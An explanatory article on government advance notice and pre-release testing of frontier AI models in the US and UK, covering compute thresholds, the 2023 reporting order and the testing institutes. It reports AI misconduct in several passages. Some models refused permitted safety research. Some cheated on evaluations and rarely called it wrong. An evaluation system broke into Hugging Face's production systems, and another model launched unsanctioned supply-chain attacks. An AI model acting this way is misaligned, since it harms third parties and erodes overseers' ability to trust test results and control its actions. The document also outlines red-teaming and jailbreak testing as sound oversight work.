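# Government advance notice and pre-release testing of frontier AI models

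## What advance notice, government testing and data retention involve

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. The developers that train these models decide for themselves when to release them, and for years most governments learned about a new model when everyone else did. Since 2023 the United States, Britain, the European Union and China have set up arrangements to change that. Some rely on advance notice, in which the developer tells a government about a model before or during training, or before release. Others add pre-deployment testing, done before outside users can reach the model. Much of this testing is red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model do harm or to defeat its safeguards, the trained refusals and filters that stop it from giving dangerous help. A few arrangements also oblige or encourage developers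 to keep data for later checks.

Governments want advance notice, testing and data retention largely because they know less about advanced AI than the companies that build it. The Center for a New American Security (2025), a Washington think tank, found that technical expertise in the field was concentrated in a handful of companies, with the US government "playing catch-up".

### From training run to general release

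*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) describes the two stages in which developers build a model. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text, and acquires a great deal of knowledge in the process. In post-training, the developer tunes it to follow instructions, adds skills such as tool use, and builds in safety measures. A model that has only been pre-trained may already have dangerous knowledge but has not been trained to refuse requests. Testing the worst a model could do therefore requires a different version from testing what customers will get.

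Next the developer's own staff start using the model, sometimes long before anyone outside does. Harm can begin at this stage, before a rule that applies only at release would take effect. *AI systems are getting more powerful*, published by Tech Policy Press, describes a case from the summer of 2026. During an evaluation of hacking ability, a system using OpenAI's models found a security loophole and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face noticed the break-in and stopped it by itself, and OpenAI took another five days to realise that its test was the cause.

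Some developers then run a limited preview for trusted partners (organisations allowed to use a model before, or instead of, the general public). General release follows, either through an app or paid interface on the developer's own servers, or by publishing the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) for anyone to download. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers but cannot recall weights that have been downloaded.

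A government can step in at any of these points, the earliest being before training. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model's lifecycle as starting with its large pre-training run, and developers may have to give notice before training ends because they allocate computing resources in advance. Most government testing happens between post-training and release. Testers at that stage usually work on a development checkpoint, a saved version of an unfinished model, which may differ from the version customers receive. During a preview, officials can try to influence who is on the partner list. After release, they can watch for misuse, collect incident reports, or seek the model's withdrawal.

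### Telling, testing, changing, blocking

A government may hold any of four separate powers, though public debate tends to treat them as one. The weakest is advance notice, in which the developer tells officials that it is planning a training run or has a model nearly ready, and may include its own test results. Officials can then prepare, ask questions and warn other agencies, but they learn only what the developer knows and passes on.

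How much officials can learn by testing a model themselves depends on the depth of their access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) gives the usual scale. With black-box access, a tester sends queries and sees the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings. White-box access covers the weights, architecture, training data and development documents. A black-box tester can find a working jailbreak, which is a way of getting the model to do what its safeguards should block. Working out why the jailbreak works, or looking for behaviour that ordinary queries do not trigger, generally requires deeper access.

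Neither power gives a government any say over the product. A government needs a further power to demand changes, such as a stronger filter on biology questions. Testers often get such changes without it, since most developers would rather fix a flaw than release a model with it, but a developer that cooperates voluntarily can stop cooperating. The strongest power is to block a release or force a withdrawal. Its strictest form is licensing, under which a developer may not release a model until a government approves it. A looser form permits release by default and lets the government intervene.

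Press coverage that makes voluntary testing sound compulsory is easy to find. The headline of SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) suggests compulsion, but the article describes voluntary evaluations by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. The June 2026 US order on early access is easy to misread in a similar way. It created a review window of up to 30 days but, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) noted, gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

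### Consent, law and pressure

Any of these powers can rest on a developer's consent. In July 2023 companies promised the US government internal and external red-teaming, though the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) limited the promise to models more powerful overall than any then on the market. The latest example is the accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments. It centres on independent audits and internal controls, and *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) treats it as a continuation of self-regulation. The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan,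 2026). A signatory that broke a purely moral commitment would face embarrassment and perhaps worse relations with the government.

A mandatory arrangement is required by law and carries a penalty, such as the fines the European Commission has been able to impose on developers since August 2026.

Many arrangements fall between voluntary and mandatory. The government has no legal power to insist, but it buys the company's products, controls its exports and may be drafting a statute, and both sides know this. In July 2026, as the American testing framework neared its final form, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed whether it was "truly voluntary after all" among the open questions. The White House finalised the framework soon afterwards, and *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported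 it as voluntary. What happens to a developer that declines is better evidence of whether testing is voluntary than the label is.

### Which models count: computation and capability

Rules also need a way of picking out the models they cover. One is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation, counted in arithmetic operations, above which a rule applies. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes such thresholds as "simple and clean, albeit imprecise", a way of pre-selecting potentially dangerous models for closer scrutiny. The arithmetic is short:

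C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D the number of training tokens. The appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, explains the factor of 6. Passing text forward through the model requires two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Passing the errors back to adjust the parameters takes about four more, which brings the total to about six.

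Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

This matches Meta's own figure. It is nearly four times the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ and a little over a third of the 10²⁶ threshold in the 2023 US reporting order. The same model would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach the US threshold.

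A developer can also calculate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that peak it achieves. One European Commission example uses Nvidia's H100 chip, at 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation. At those rates, Meta's run would occupy 10,000 chips for about three months. The main practical advantage of the compute trigger is that a run this large has to be planned, so the developer knows roughly how much compute a model will use before training it.

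Training computation does not fully reflect a model's size or capabilities. In a mixture-of-experts model, only some of the parameters work on each token, and *UberWeb* (2026) follows the common practice of counting only those. A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active at a time, trained on the same text as Llama, would come out at about 4.7 × 10²⁴ operations. That is under both thresholds, though the model has more than twice Llama's total parameters. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that trains one model on the outputs of another, a process called distillation, need not count the computation used to train the parent model. Training computation also doesn't include what a model gains later from better tools or more time to reason.

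The meaning of a fixed line also drifts. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models the relation roughly as

capability = k × log(training computation) + b

where k is the return on extra computation and b rises as training methods improve. When b goes up, a model can reach the same capability with less computation, so stronger and stronger models fit under the old line. Training budgets grow at the same time, and the line starts to take in models well behind the frontier. In April 2026 Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would probably pass the European line within months. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, had already noted the objection, from the researcher Sara Hooker, that such thresholds may quickly become obsolete.

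The alternative is to measure what a model can do, as the June 2026 US order does with a classified threshold for hacking ability. A capability trigger is more closely tied to the danger, and a model cannot avoid it merely because it was trained cheaply. But it requires a model to test, so it cannot prompt notice before training. It also misses abilities it doesn't measure, so a model that is mediocre at hacking may still be good at biology. And an unskilled tester will score a model below its real ability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats capability as an imperfect proxy for risk and computation as a more distant one, and concludes that the two kinds of threshold are not substitutes. The natural approach is to use computation to decide which models to examine and capability to decide what to do about them.

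### Two kinds of retention

"Data retention" can mean two things. One is traffic retention, the storage of users' prompts and a model's outputs for a set time so that misuse can be found. Reading stored requests together may reveal an attack that no single request would, such as one split into two hundred innocent-looking requests for help with code from linked accounts. Developers can also search old traffic for misuse they didn't know to look for at the time. If researchers discover a new jailbreak in March, the developer can see who was using it in February, as long as it still has those records. The drawback is that private conversations stay on a server for longer. Traffic retention also doesn't work for models that users download and run on their own machines, because the developer receives none of the traffic.

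Record retention means that a developer keeps its own test results and safety documents so that an authority can inspect them later. The European Commission, for instance, expects developers to keep technical documentation up to date throughout the model's life and to supply it to the EU's AI Office on request. Inspectors can use such records to compare a company's public claims with its internal results, and to check whether a test took place before or after the decision to release. The records contain nothing about misuse that the company never noticed or tests it never ran.

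Reconstructing incidents like the one at Hugging Face requires logs of what a model did inside the developer's own systems. A rule about customers' prompts, or one about safety reports, could easily leave those logs out.

### The case for testing before release

The most concrete reason for advance notice is to give defenders time to patch software. Attackers and defenders can both use a model that finds flaws, and a head start lets defenders repair some of the flaws first. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that one frontier developer told an outside evaluator its model could use the open internet as an "exploit finder".

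Intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories also have classified information that developers lack about how states hack and which steps in making a weapon are hard. A company cannot write a good test for these dangers without the classified details, which officials cannot share, but officials can run the test themselves.

Outside testing also checks developers' own claims. Hurel and colleagues observe that the pace and commercial pressure of frontier development can leave even well-meaning developers with blind spots. An outsider can confirm that the company's tests were sound, try different methods, and supply skills the company lacks.

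### The case against

Delay reduces the developer's sales and keeps any benefits of the model from users, including the defenders who wanted the head start. If a rival abroad does not have to wait, the testing country may also fall behind. A country that hosts few frontier developers faces the further risk that companies will not release their models there. Britain's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, made this argument against mandatory testing in December 2026, warning that unilateral legislation could restrict access to technology from overseas, as Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reported.

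Every additional tester is another place from which a model can leak. Hurel and colleagues, whose project Google supported, list model theft, accidental exposure, stolen credentials and access that outlasts the evaluation among the risks. They write about private evaluators, but the same risks apply to a government laboratory, which foreign intelligence services have more reason to target. Giving testers deeper access makes their tests more informative, but it also increases the damage a leak could do.

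Some people who don't object to testing itself worry about political abuse. An official who sees every model before release could favour a friendly company, punish a critical one, or press for changes unrelated to safety. Vague rules make this easier. The Federation of American Scientists, in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, criticises the June 2026 order for combining the roles of standard-setter and verifier without outside validation, and for setting no criteria for who counts as a trusted partner.

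Testers object that a pass can give false assurance. A model may pass because it is safe or because the test was weak, and the public hears "tested by the government" either way. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) says that systems often perform differently in tests than in real conditions. High scores on a familiar test may mean only that developers trained on it. New tests are expensive. An evaluator interviewed by Axios had been asked for a harder hacking test built on unpublished software flaws, which sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each. He would have had to bid for them against the Russian and North Korean governments.

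## The 2023 US order requiring reports on large training runs

Three months after the voluntary red-teaming promises of July 2023, President Joe Biden required developers to report their test results to the government. Executive Order 14110, which he signed on 30 October 2023, mostly assigned tasks to federal agencies, but section 4.2 told the Commerce Department to start requiring reports from developers within 90 days. Because a president needs statutory authority to impose such a duty on private companies, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, before Commerce had turned the duty into a permanent rule.

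### What section 4.2 required

The Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) required reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to develop them. These were broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks and evading human control by deception. The definition covered such models even if they had safeguards, such as training to refuse these tasks.

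Such a company had to tell the government about its current and planned training, including how it protected the training process against sophisticated attackers. It had to disclose who owned the model's weights, who held them, and how it protected them. It also had to report its red-team results and describe what it had done to improve them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance on red-team tests. Until it did, companies were to report any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

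The order left Commerce to decide which models the reporting requirement covered, and set compute thresholds to apply until it did. The threshold was 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes, and 10²⁶ for other models. A model trained on genomes hardly fits the order's definition, which required models to be "applicable across a wide range of contexts", but the interim thresholds applied to "any model" above them.

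A separate duty covered hardware. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power, whether or not they trained models themselves. The interim line was a theoretical peak of 10²⁰ operations per second, in a single data centre with networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. That is about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at the speed the European Commission uses in its example. A cluster of that size, running at half its peak, would reach the model threshold in about 23 days:

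10²⁶ ÷ (0.5 × 10²⁰) = 2 × 10⁶ seconds

Officials could therefore use the reports on computing clusters to identify who could carry out a reportable training run, even if nobody had announced one. Section 4.2 also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. Biden invoked emergency economic powers for that part instead of the Defense Production Act.

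### What companies reported in 2024

On 29 January 2024, just after the 90 days ran out, the White House announced that it had used the Act to compel reports. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024), developers of the most powerful systems "now must share" safety test results and other vital information with Commerce. The announcement did not explain how. In September, Commerce disclosed in a Federal Register notice (2024) that its Bureau of Industry and Security had sent a mandatory survey on 26 January to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use models. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) concluded that the White House was probably referring to this survey.

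Companies answered the survey, and the bureau wrote in the notice that their answers included information that section 4.2 called for. On the order's first anniversary, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments in the Year* (2024) listed the results of red-team tests, plans to train powerful models, and possession of large computing clusters among the things companies had reported to Commerce. It does not mention the security of model weights, which the order also required companies to report on.

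These documents show that reporting took place, but they come from the government that ordered it, and they don't name any company or describe any test result. The Bureau of Industry and Security treats all survey answers as confidential, and by law an official who wilfully discloses them without authority faces up to a year in prison. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the reports were thorough or whether any official acted on them.

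The reports may also have contained little about models that met the threshold. Commerce estimated in September 2024 that "all or virtually all models in use" had been trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If so, most of the red-team results it received that year must have concerned smaller models or ones still in development.

### The proposed quarterly rule

The survey was done only once, but the order called for information "on an ongoing basis". On 9 September 2024 the bureau proposed a rule to make the reporting regular. It would have applied to American companies and their foreign branches, to citizens and permanent residents, and to anyone located in the United States. Commerce thought that between zero and 15 companies were over the thresholds at the time.

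The proposal kept the general threshold of 10²⁶ operations and left biological models to a separate survey. For clusters, it raised the networking speed threshold from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that the machines be in a single data centre, so clusters spread over several sites would also have been covered.

A company would have had to email the bureau on the 15th of January, April, July and October if it was carrying out a reportable training run or acquiring a reportable cluster, or planned to within six months. The bureau would then send questions, which the company would have to answer within 30 days. The questions had to cover the subjects in section 4.2 (training, weights, red-team results) and could extend to anything else about safety, reliability or national security. The company would have 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify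 an unclear one. After its reportable activity ended, it would have to confirm in seven consecutive quarters that it had nothing new to report before it could stop notifying the bureau.

The six-month horizon worked better for training runs planned long in advance than for those decided on quickly. A company that decided on 16 April to start a run in May would not have had to report it until 15 July, and might not have given detailed answers until mid-August. The run could have finished in June on a cluster just large enough to be reportable. No deadline was tied to a model's release.

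The bureau's existing survey regulations set the penalties. If a company did not answer, the bureau could issue a subpoena and then ask a federal court to enforce it. Wilful failure to comply was a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is negligible for a company that can afford a training run of this size. A court order, or the prospect of prosecution for the executive responsible, would have put more pressure on the company to comply.

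### How the duty ended

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as one of 78 items in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). He gave reasons concerning diversity programmes, the border and climate policy, but none specific to AI reporting. He also told two of his policy directors to review all agency actions taken under the revoked orders, and to rescind, replace or amend them as appropriate.

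Commerce never finalized the proposal, so no quarterly notifications came due. The proposal would have added section 702.7 to the bureau's regulations, but in July 2026 part 702 still ended at section 702.6 in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

A later administration could probably send AI companies another survey without new legislation. The bureau's general survey regulations remain in place, and under the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, a president may demand information while the Defense Production Act is in effect and for two years afterwards. The Trump administration's June 2026 order, which the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes as similar to the 2023 order in some of its tasks, made early access to models voluntary.

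### Did the Defense Production Act allow it?

Critics argued from the start that the Defense Production Act could not support standing reports on AI. Ashley Mehra makes the fullest version of this case in *Executive Orders on AI* (2025), a policy brief for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre. Mehra concedes that the Act's information clause is broad, letting a president require reports and records from anyone, as "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion". But the clause ties that discretion to enforcing or administering the Act, which Congress wrote to secure things the country might run short of in a crisis. Truman and Eisenhower used it to expand industry during the Korean War, and later presidents used it for energy, vaccines and ventilators. AI was not in short supply, so on this view Biden was using a law meant for emergencies to gather material for future regulation.

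Mehra adds that courts might apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to read unclear statutes as granting powers of great economic or political significance. The brief also draws on *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, in which a federal appeals court required a clear link between a president's order and the purposes of the statute he invoked.

Commerce had made its case in the September notice. The same clause expressly allows the government to collect information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. The department argued that makers of aircraft, tanks, missile launchers, signals intelligence products and cybersecurity products already used AI, so officials needed to know who could build advanced models, whether the models were reliable enough for military use, whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them, and what an enemy could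 do with similar ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security had long conducted such surveys of defence-related industries, and its *U.S. Industrial Base Surveys Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2015) had codified the procedures.

The reply to Mehra is strong on the link to defence. Mehra portrays the reporting duty as a response to general social harms such as discrimination and job losses, but the passages quoted for this come from the order's opening statements of purpose and principle. Section 4.2, which imposes the duty, names national defence and the protection of critical infrastructure. Mehra also accepts that courts would probably defer to a president who required AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries, and part of what Commerce was asking for was close to this.

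The major questions argument looks weak too. Mehra gives no cost figures but expects heavy spending on compliance and possible product delays. Commerce estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year for all new respondents combined. Even at $500 an hour, that would be $2.5 million a year. The proposal also would not have required companies to wait before releasing a model.

The objection has more force against the permanent rule than against the survey. The bureau's regulations define a survey as something that supports an assessment of an industry or technology and "the development of a corresponding study". Quarterly reporting with no end date and open-ended questions about safety looks more like supervision than a study. But the Act says only that the power to obtain information "includes" industry studies, so a court could have upheld reports that served some other defence purpose. The survey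 was probably lawful, and the rule was defensible but less certain to survive a challenge. Trump revoked the order before any court had to decide.

The order set a precedent for applying the Defense Production Act to AI, and that precedent still mattered after the order ended. Republicans had called the order's reporting duty "overreach". In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, points out that Biden had used only the Act's power to gather information, while Hegseth was probably invoking its much stronger power to compel production. Still, Biden's use of the Act had made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the law did not apply to AI at all.

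### Reports without government tests

Section 4.2 entitled officials to the results of companies' tests but did not require companies to carry out any particular test. Until the official guidance came out, it covered only tests "the company has conducted". A developer that had never checked whether its model could help with biological weapons therefore had no result to report. Commerce could have asked why the developer hadn't checked, and a blank answer would have stood out beside other companies' detailed ones.

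The order did not require developers to give government testers access to the models they reported on. The Defense Production Act allows inspection of a company's records, premises and property, but the proposed rule relied on written questions and answers. It also did not require developers to keep their test records for any set period, though the Act would have allowed that too. An official who doubted a red-team result could ask for clarification within seven days, but had no way under the rule to repeat the test.

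The government could not use section 4.2 to stop a release. The penalties were for failing to report, so a company that truthfully reported alarming results had met its obligation and could release the model the next day. The Commerce Department described the information as a basis for deciding whether to invest in defence industries or take other action, and the law firm Mayer Brown thought the reports might lead to further licensing controls. Any such step would have needed a separate legal power.

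The reporting requirement covered models that a company used only internally, and it could alert officials months before a model was ready to test. For testing, the administration relied on voluntary agreements. According to the White House, by October 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, had begun testing major new models before release under agreements with two leading developers.

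## Voluntary testing by the American and British AI institutes

The two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed in August 2024 although no law required it. In their pledges to the White House a year earlier, they had promised outside red-teaming but had not given any government office access to a model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, had already announced in February 2024 that it had begun testing models before release. That April, AISI and its American counterpart agreed to test models jointly, share access to them and exchange staff.

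### What the developers agreed to

The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes each company's memorandum as a framework for giving the institute access to major new models. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, adds that the institute was to have access both before and after public release, and that the memoranda were not legally binding. In return, the institute planned to work with the British institute to suggest safety improvements to both companies, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Team With US Government on Safe AI Testing*.

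The Trump administration renamed the American institute CAISI in June 2025 and kept the arrangement. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements on 5 May 2026. By then CAISI had renegotiated the two older agreements to suit the administration's priorities, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reported. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) reports that developers "may" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards under the new agreements. Under that wording, a developer that supplies only its finished, filtered product still complies.

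CAISI has since been renamed again and is now CAISSI, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The change probably follows from an order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reports the order. Most documents about the center's testing still call it CAISI. The center's job is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

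AISI also gets its access under voluntary agreements with the major labs, according to Country News' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*. In September 2025 AISI described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaboration. That December it expanded its collaboration with Google DeepMind under a new research memorandum, and on 5 May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft, the same day Microsoft signed with CAISI.

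The public descriptions of these agreements are all vague about timing. The 2024 announcement promised access before release but set no minimum number of days, so a developer could comply by handing over a model a week before launch. The descriptions give even less detail about confidentiality and publication. AISI publishes many of its findings under its own name, including unflattering ones about companies that give it access. CAISI has turned out to need the White House's tolerance to publish.

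### How a government test works

Testers first choose which version of the model to test. A released model's safeguards usually include classifiers that filter its inputs and outputs. If a filtered model fails to carry out a cyberattack, the tester can't tell whether the model lacked the skill or a filter blocked it. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that AISI can therefore have the filters switched off when it measures capability. This test estimates what a person could do with the model after stealing its weights or getting past its safeguards. Testers then need the protected version to find out how hard the safeguards are to get past.

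The model also needs tools and enough computation. Standard tests cap how much computation an agent (a model that works through many steps by itself) may use on a task. AISI found that raising the cap changes how capable the model appears, and work with the company Irregular showed that testers must give recent models a lot of computation to see how well they can hack. A tester who stops early to save time can easily get a misleadingly reassuring result.

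The basic test of hacking ability is a capture-the-flag challenge. The tester hides a "flag", a string of letters and numbers, in a simulated system, and the model has to find it by taking compiled code apart or exploiting a security flaw. Scoring is simple because the model either produces the flag or doesn't. Real attacks involve many such steps in sequence, so the institutes also use cyber ranges, simulated networks the model has to work its way through.

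Abilities in biology and chemistry are harder to test because testers cannot ask a model to make a weapon and see whether it works, so they use substitutes. In one early method, AISI asked a model hundreds of questions and scored the answers automatically. It later developed long tasks that resemble the work of a scientific assistant, and in October 2026 it published a test of whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, restricting who may download those tools gives less protection than it seems to.

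Officials most want to know a model's uplift, meaning how much better a person does with the model than without it. Measuring uplift requires human participants and usually a comparison group. CAISI's guide to measuring it is a draft, open for public comment until 22 February 2027, according to NIST's list of CAISI publications.

With the safeguards back on, red-teamers try to defeat them. They look mainly for a universal jailbreak, which works across a wide range of harmful requests, and record how long it takes to find one. In December 2025 the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that this time had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase. AISI could still get past the safeguards of every system it had tested.

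The number of hours experts need to break a safeguard is a reasonable measure of its strength, but it depends on their methods. Two months after that announcement, AISI published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker with a tool like that needs much less skilled labour, so a developer cannot assume that a safeguard that took experts "several hours" to break will continue to take that long.

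Testers have to read what a model did before trusting its score, because undetected cheating makes a model look more capable than it is. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as reaching a goal through a shortcut that the task forbids or was never meant to allow. Every model AISI checked for cheating tried it at least some of the time. Some searched the internet for the solution, while others attacked machines outside the target or probed the testing software for the answer. Asking the model is little help, because models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI uses a second AI model to flag suspicious runs and has people review the transcripts, which takes time.

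The testers then report to the developer, which can fix what they found and send the model back for retesting. In July 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day of the report. Fixes are retested because a patch that stops one jailbreak may leave a close variant working. CAISI did this kind of retest in 2026, when it checked the new safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

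### The joint tests of late 2024

The two institutes published their first joint pre-deployment evaluations in late 2024, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (19 November) and on OpenAI's o1 (18 December). Each institute ran its own tests of the models' abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and compared each new model with older ones. They also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards.

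The American institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 on 40 public hacking challenges. Claude solved 13 (32.5%), and o1 solved 18 (45%), including three cryptography challenges that no other model had solved. The best comparison model solved 14 (35%) in each case. In the safeguard tests, publicly known jailbreaks got past Claude's built-in protections in most cases.

The institutes tested both models before release but published their reports after the models went on sale, four weeks later for Claude and about two weeks later for o1. Customers therefore could not have used the results to decide whether to wait. The institutes also cautioned that their time and resources were limited. The scores are long out of date, but this remains the clearest public example of the two governments testing the same unreleased American models and publishing numbers.

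### What the institutes found in 2025 and 2026

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems. In its 2026 evaluations, the institute found that models' hacking ability was rising quickly. That spring it tested seven language models on two purpose-built cyber ranges, then evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and found a significant improvement on multi-step attacks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of AISI's attack simulations. On a narrower set of tasks, the length of the tasks models could finish alone had been doubling every few months, and the pace was increasing.

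In July 2026, AISI compared leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models on its hacking tests. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If these figures hold outside the tests, a government that persuades an American developer to hold back a dangerous hacking model gains perhaps half a year before something similar is free to download. Defenders can patch a lot of software in that time.

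The two institutes still work together. In July 2026 they published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. The institutes can test a model like this without an agreement with its developer once its weights are public.

AISI has also begun to test how models behave when they have a chance to misbehave. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* calls this a significantly harder scientific problem than measuring what models can do. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models, including a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in a simulated AI lab. They confirmed no sabotage, but the snapshot and another Claude model often refused to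 do the safety research. In simulations that AISI reported in September 2026, however, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

### Staff, money and permission to publish

AISI is the better established of the two institutes. It had a little over 30 technical researchers in May 2024. By March 2026 it had about 200 staff, roughly 100 of them technical experts, according to Rosa Del Mar's *Uk Aisi Institutional Capacity And Operating Model* (2026), a summary of an interview with its chief scientist. With partners, it also runs the Alignment Project, a grant programme that had reached £27 million by February 2026.

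EA Crux Project's wiki entry *US AI Safety Institute* lists an initial budget of $10 million for the American institute in March 2024. Neither sum is a current operating budget, and the American one predates both name changes, so they can't be used to compare what the two governments spend now.

The difference in political standing is easier to document. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in the job. In May the Commerce Department took down a web section about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation. Transformer also reports that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments.

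The account of the June instruction is credible. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, names the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as one of the officials who gave it. The instruction came around the time of Trump's order of 2 June, which gave the National Security Agency and other bodies a role in a new framework for early access to models. Some officials thought the order assigned others work that CAISI was already doing. On 26 June Senator Budd (2026), a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser about the reported halt. The Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) made the request public four days later.

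However, CAISI continued to publish some assessments. NIST's list includes those of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, and its successor GLM-5.3, released on 14 August. The joint work on Kimi K3 appeared in between. Either the instruction covered less than the early reports implied, or officials relaxed it within weeks.

The assessments on the list since Trump returned to office are of Chinese models. The last evaluation listed of an unreleased American model is the joint test of o1, eighteen months before the June instruction. Americans therefore have to read the British institute's website to learn what a government found in an American model. The assessments of Chinese models may also have become narrower. In August 2026 Representative Khanna (2026), a Democrat, complained to the Commerce Department that CAISI had reportedly dropped its findings on content manipulation from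 recent assessments.

### Limited time, limited access and no duty to act

Developers close to launch want results quickly, but thorough testing is slow. AISI warned in its article on cheating that faster release cycles could leave outside evaluators unable to verify their own results. Checking for cheating adds to the work, and at worst, cheating can invalidate a result. As an example, AISI cites cheating that significantly affected an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent testing organisation.

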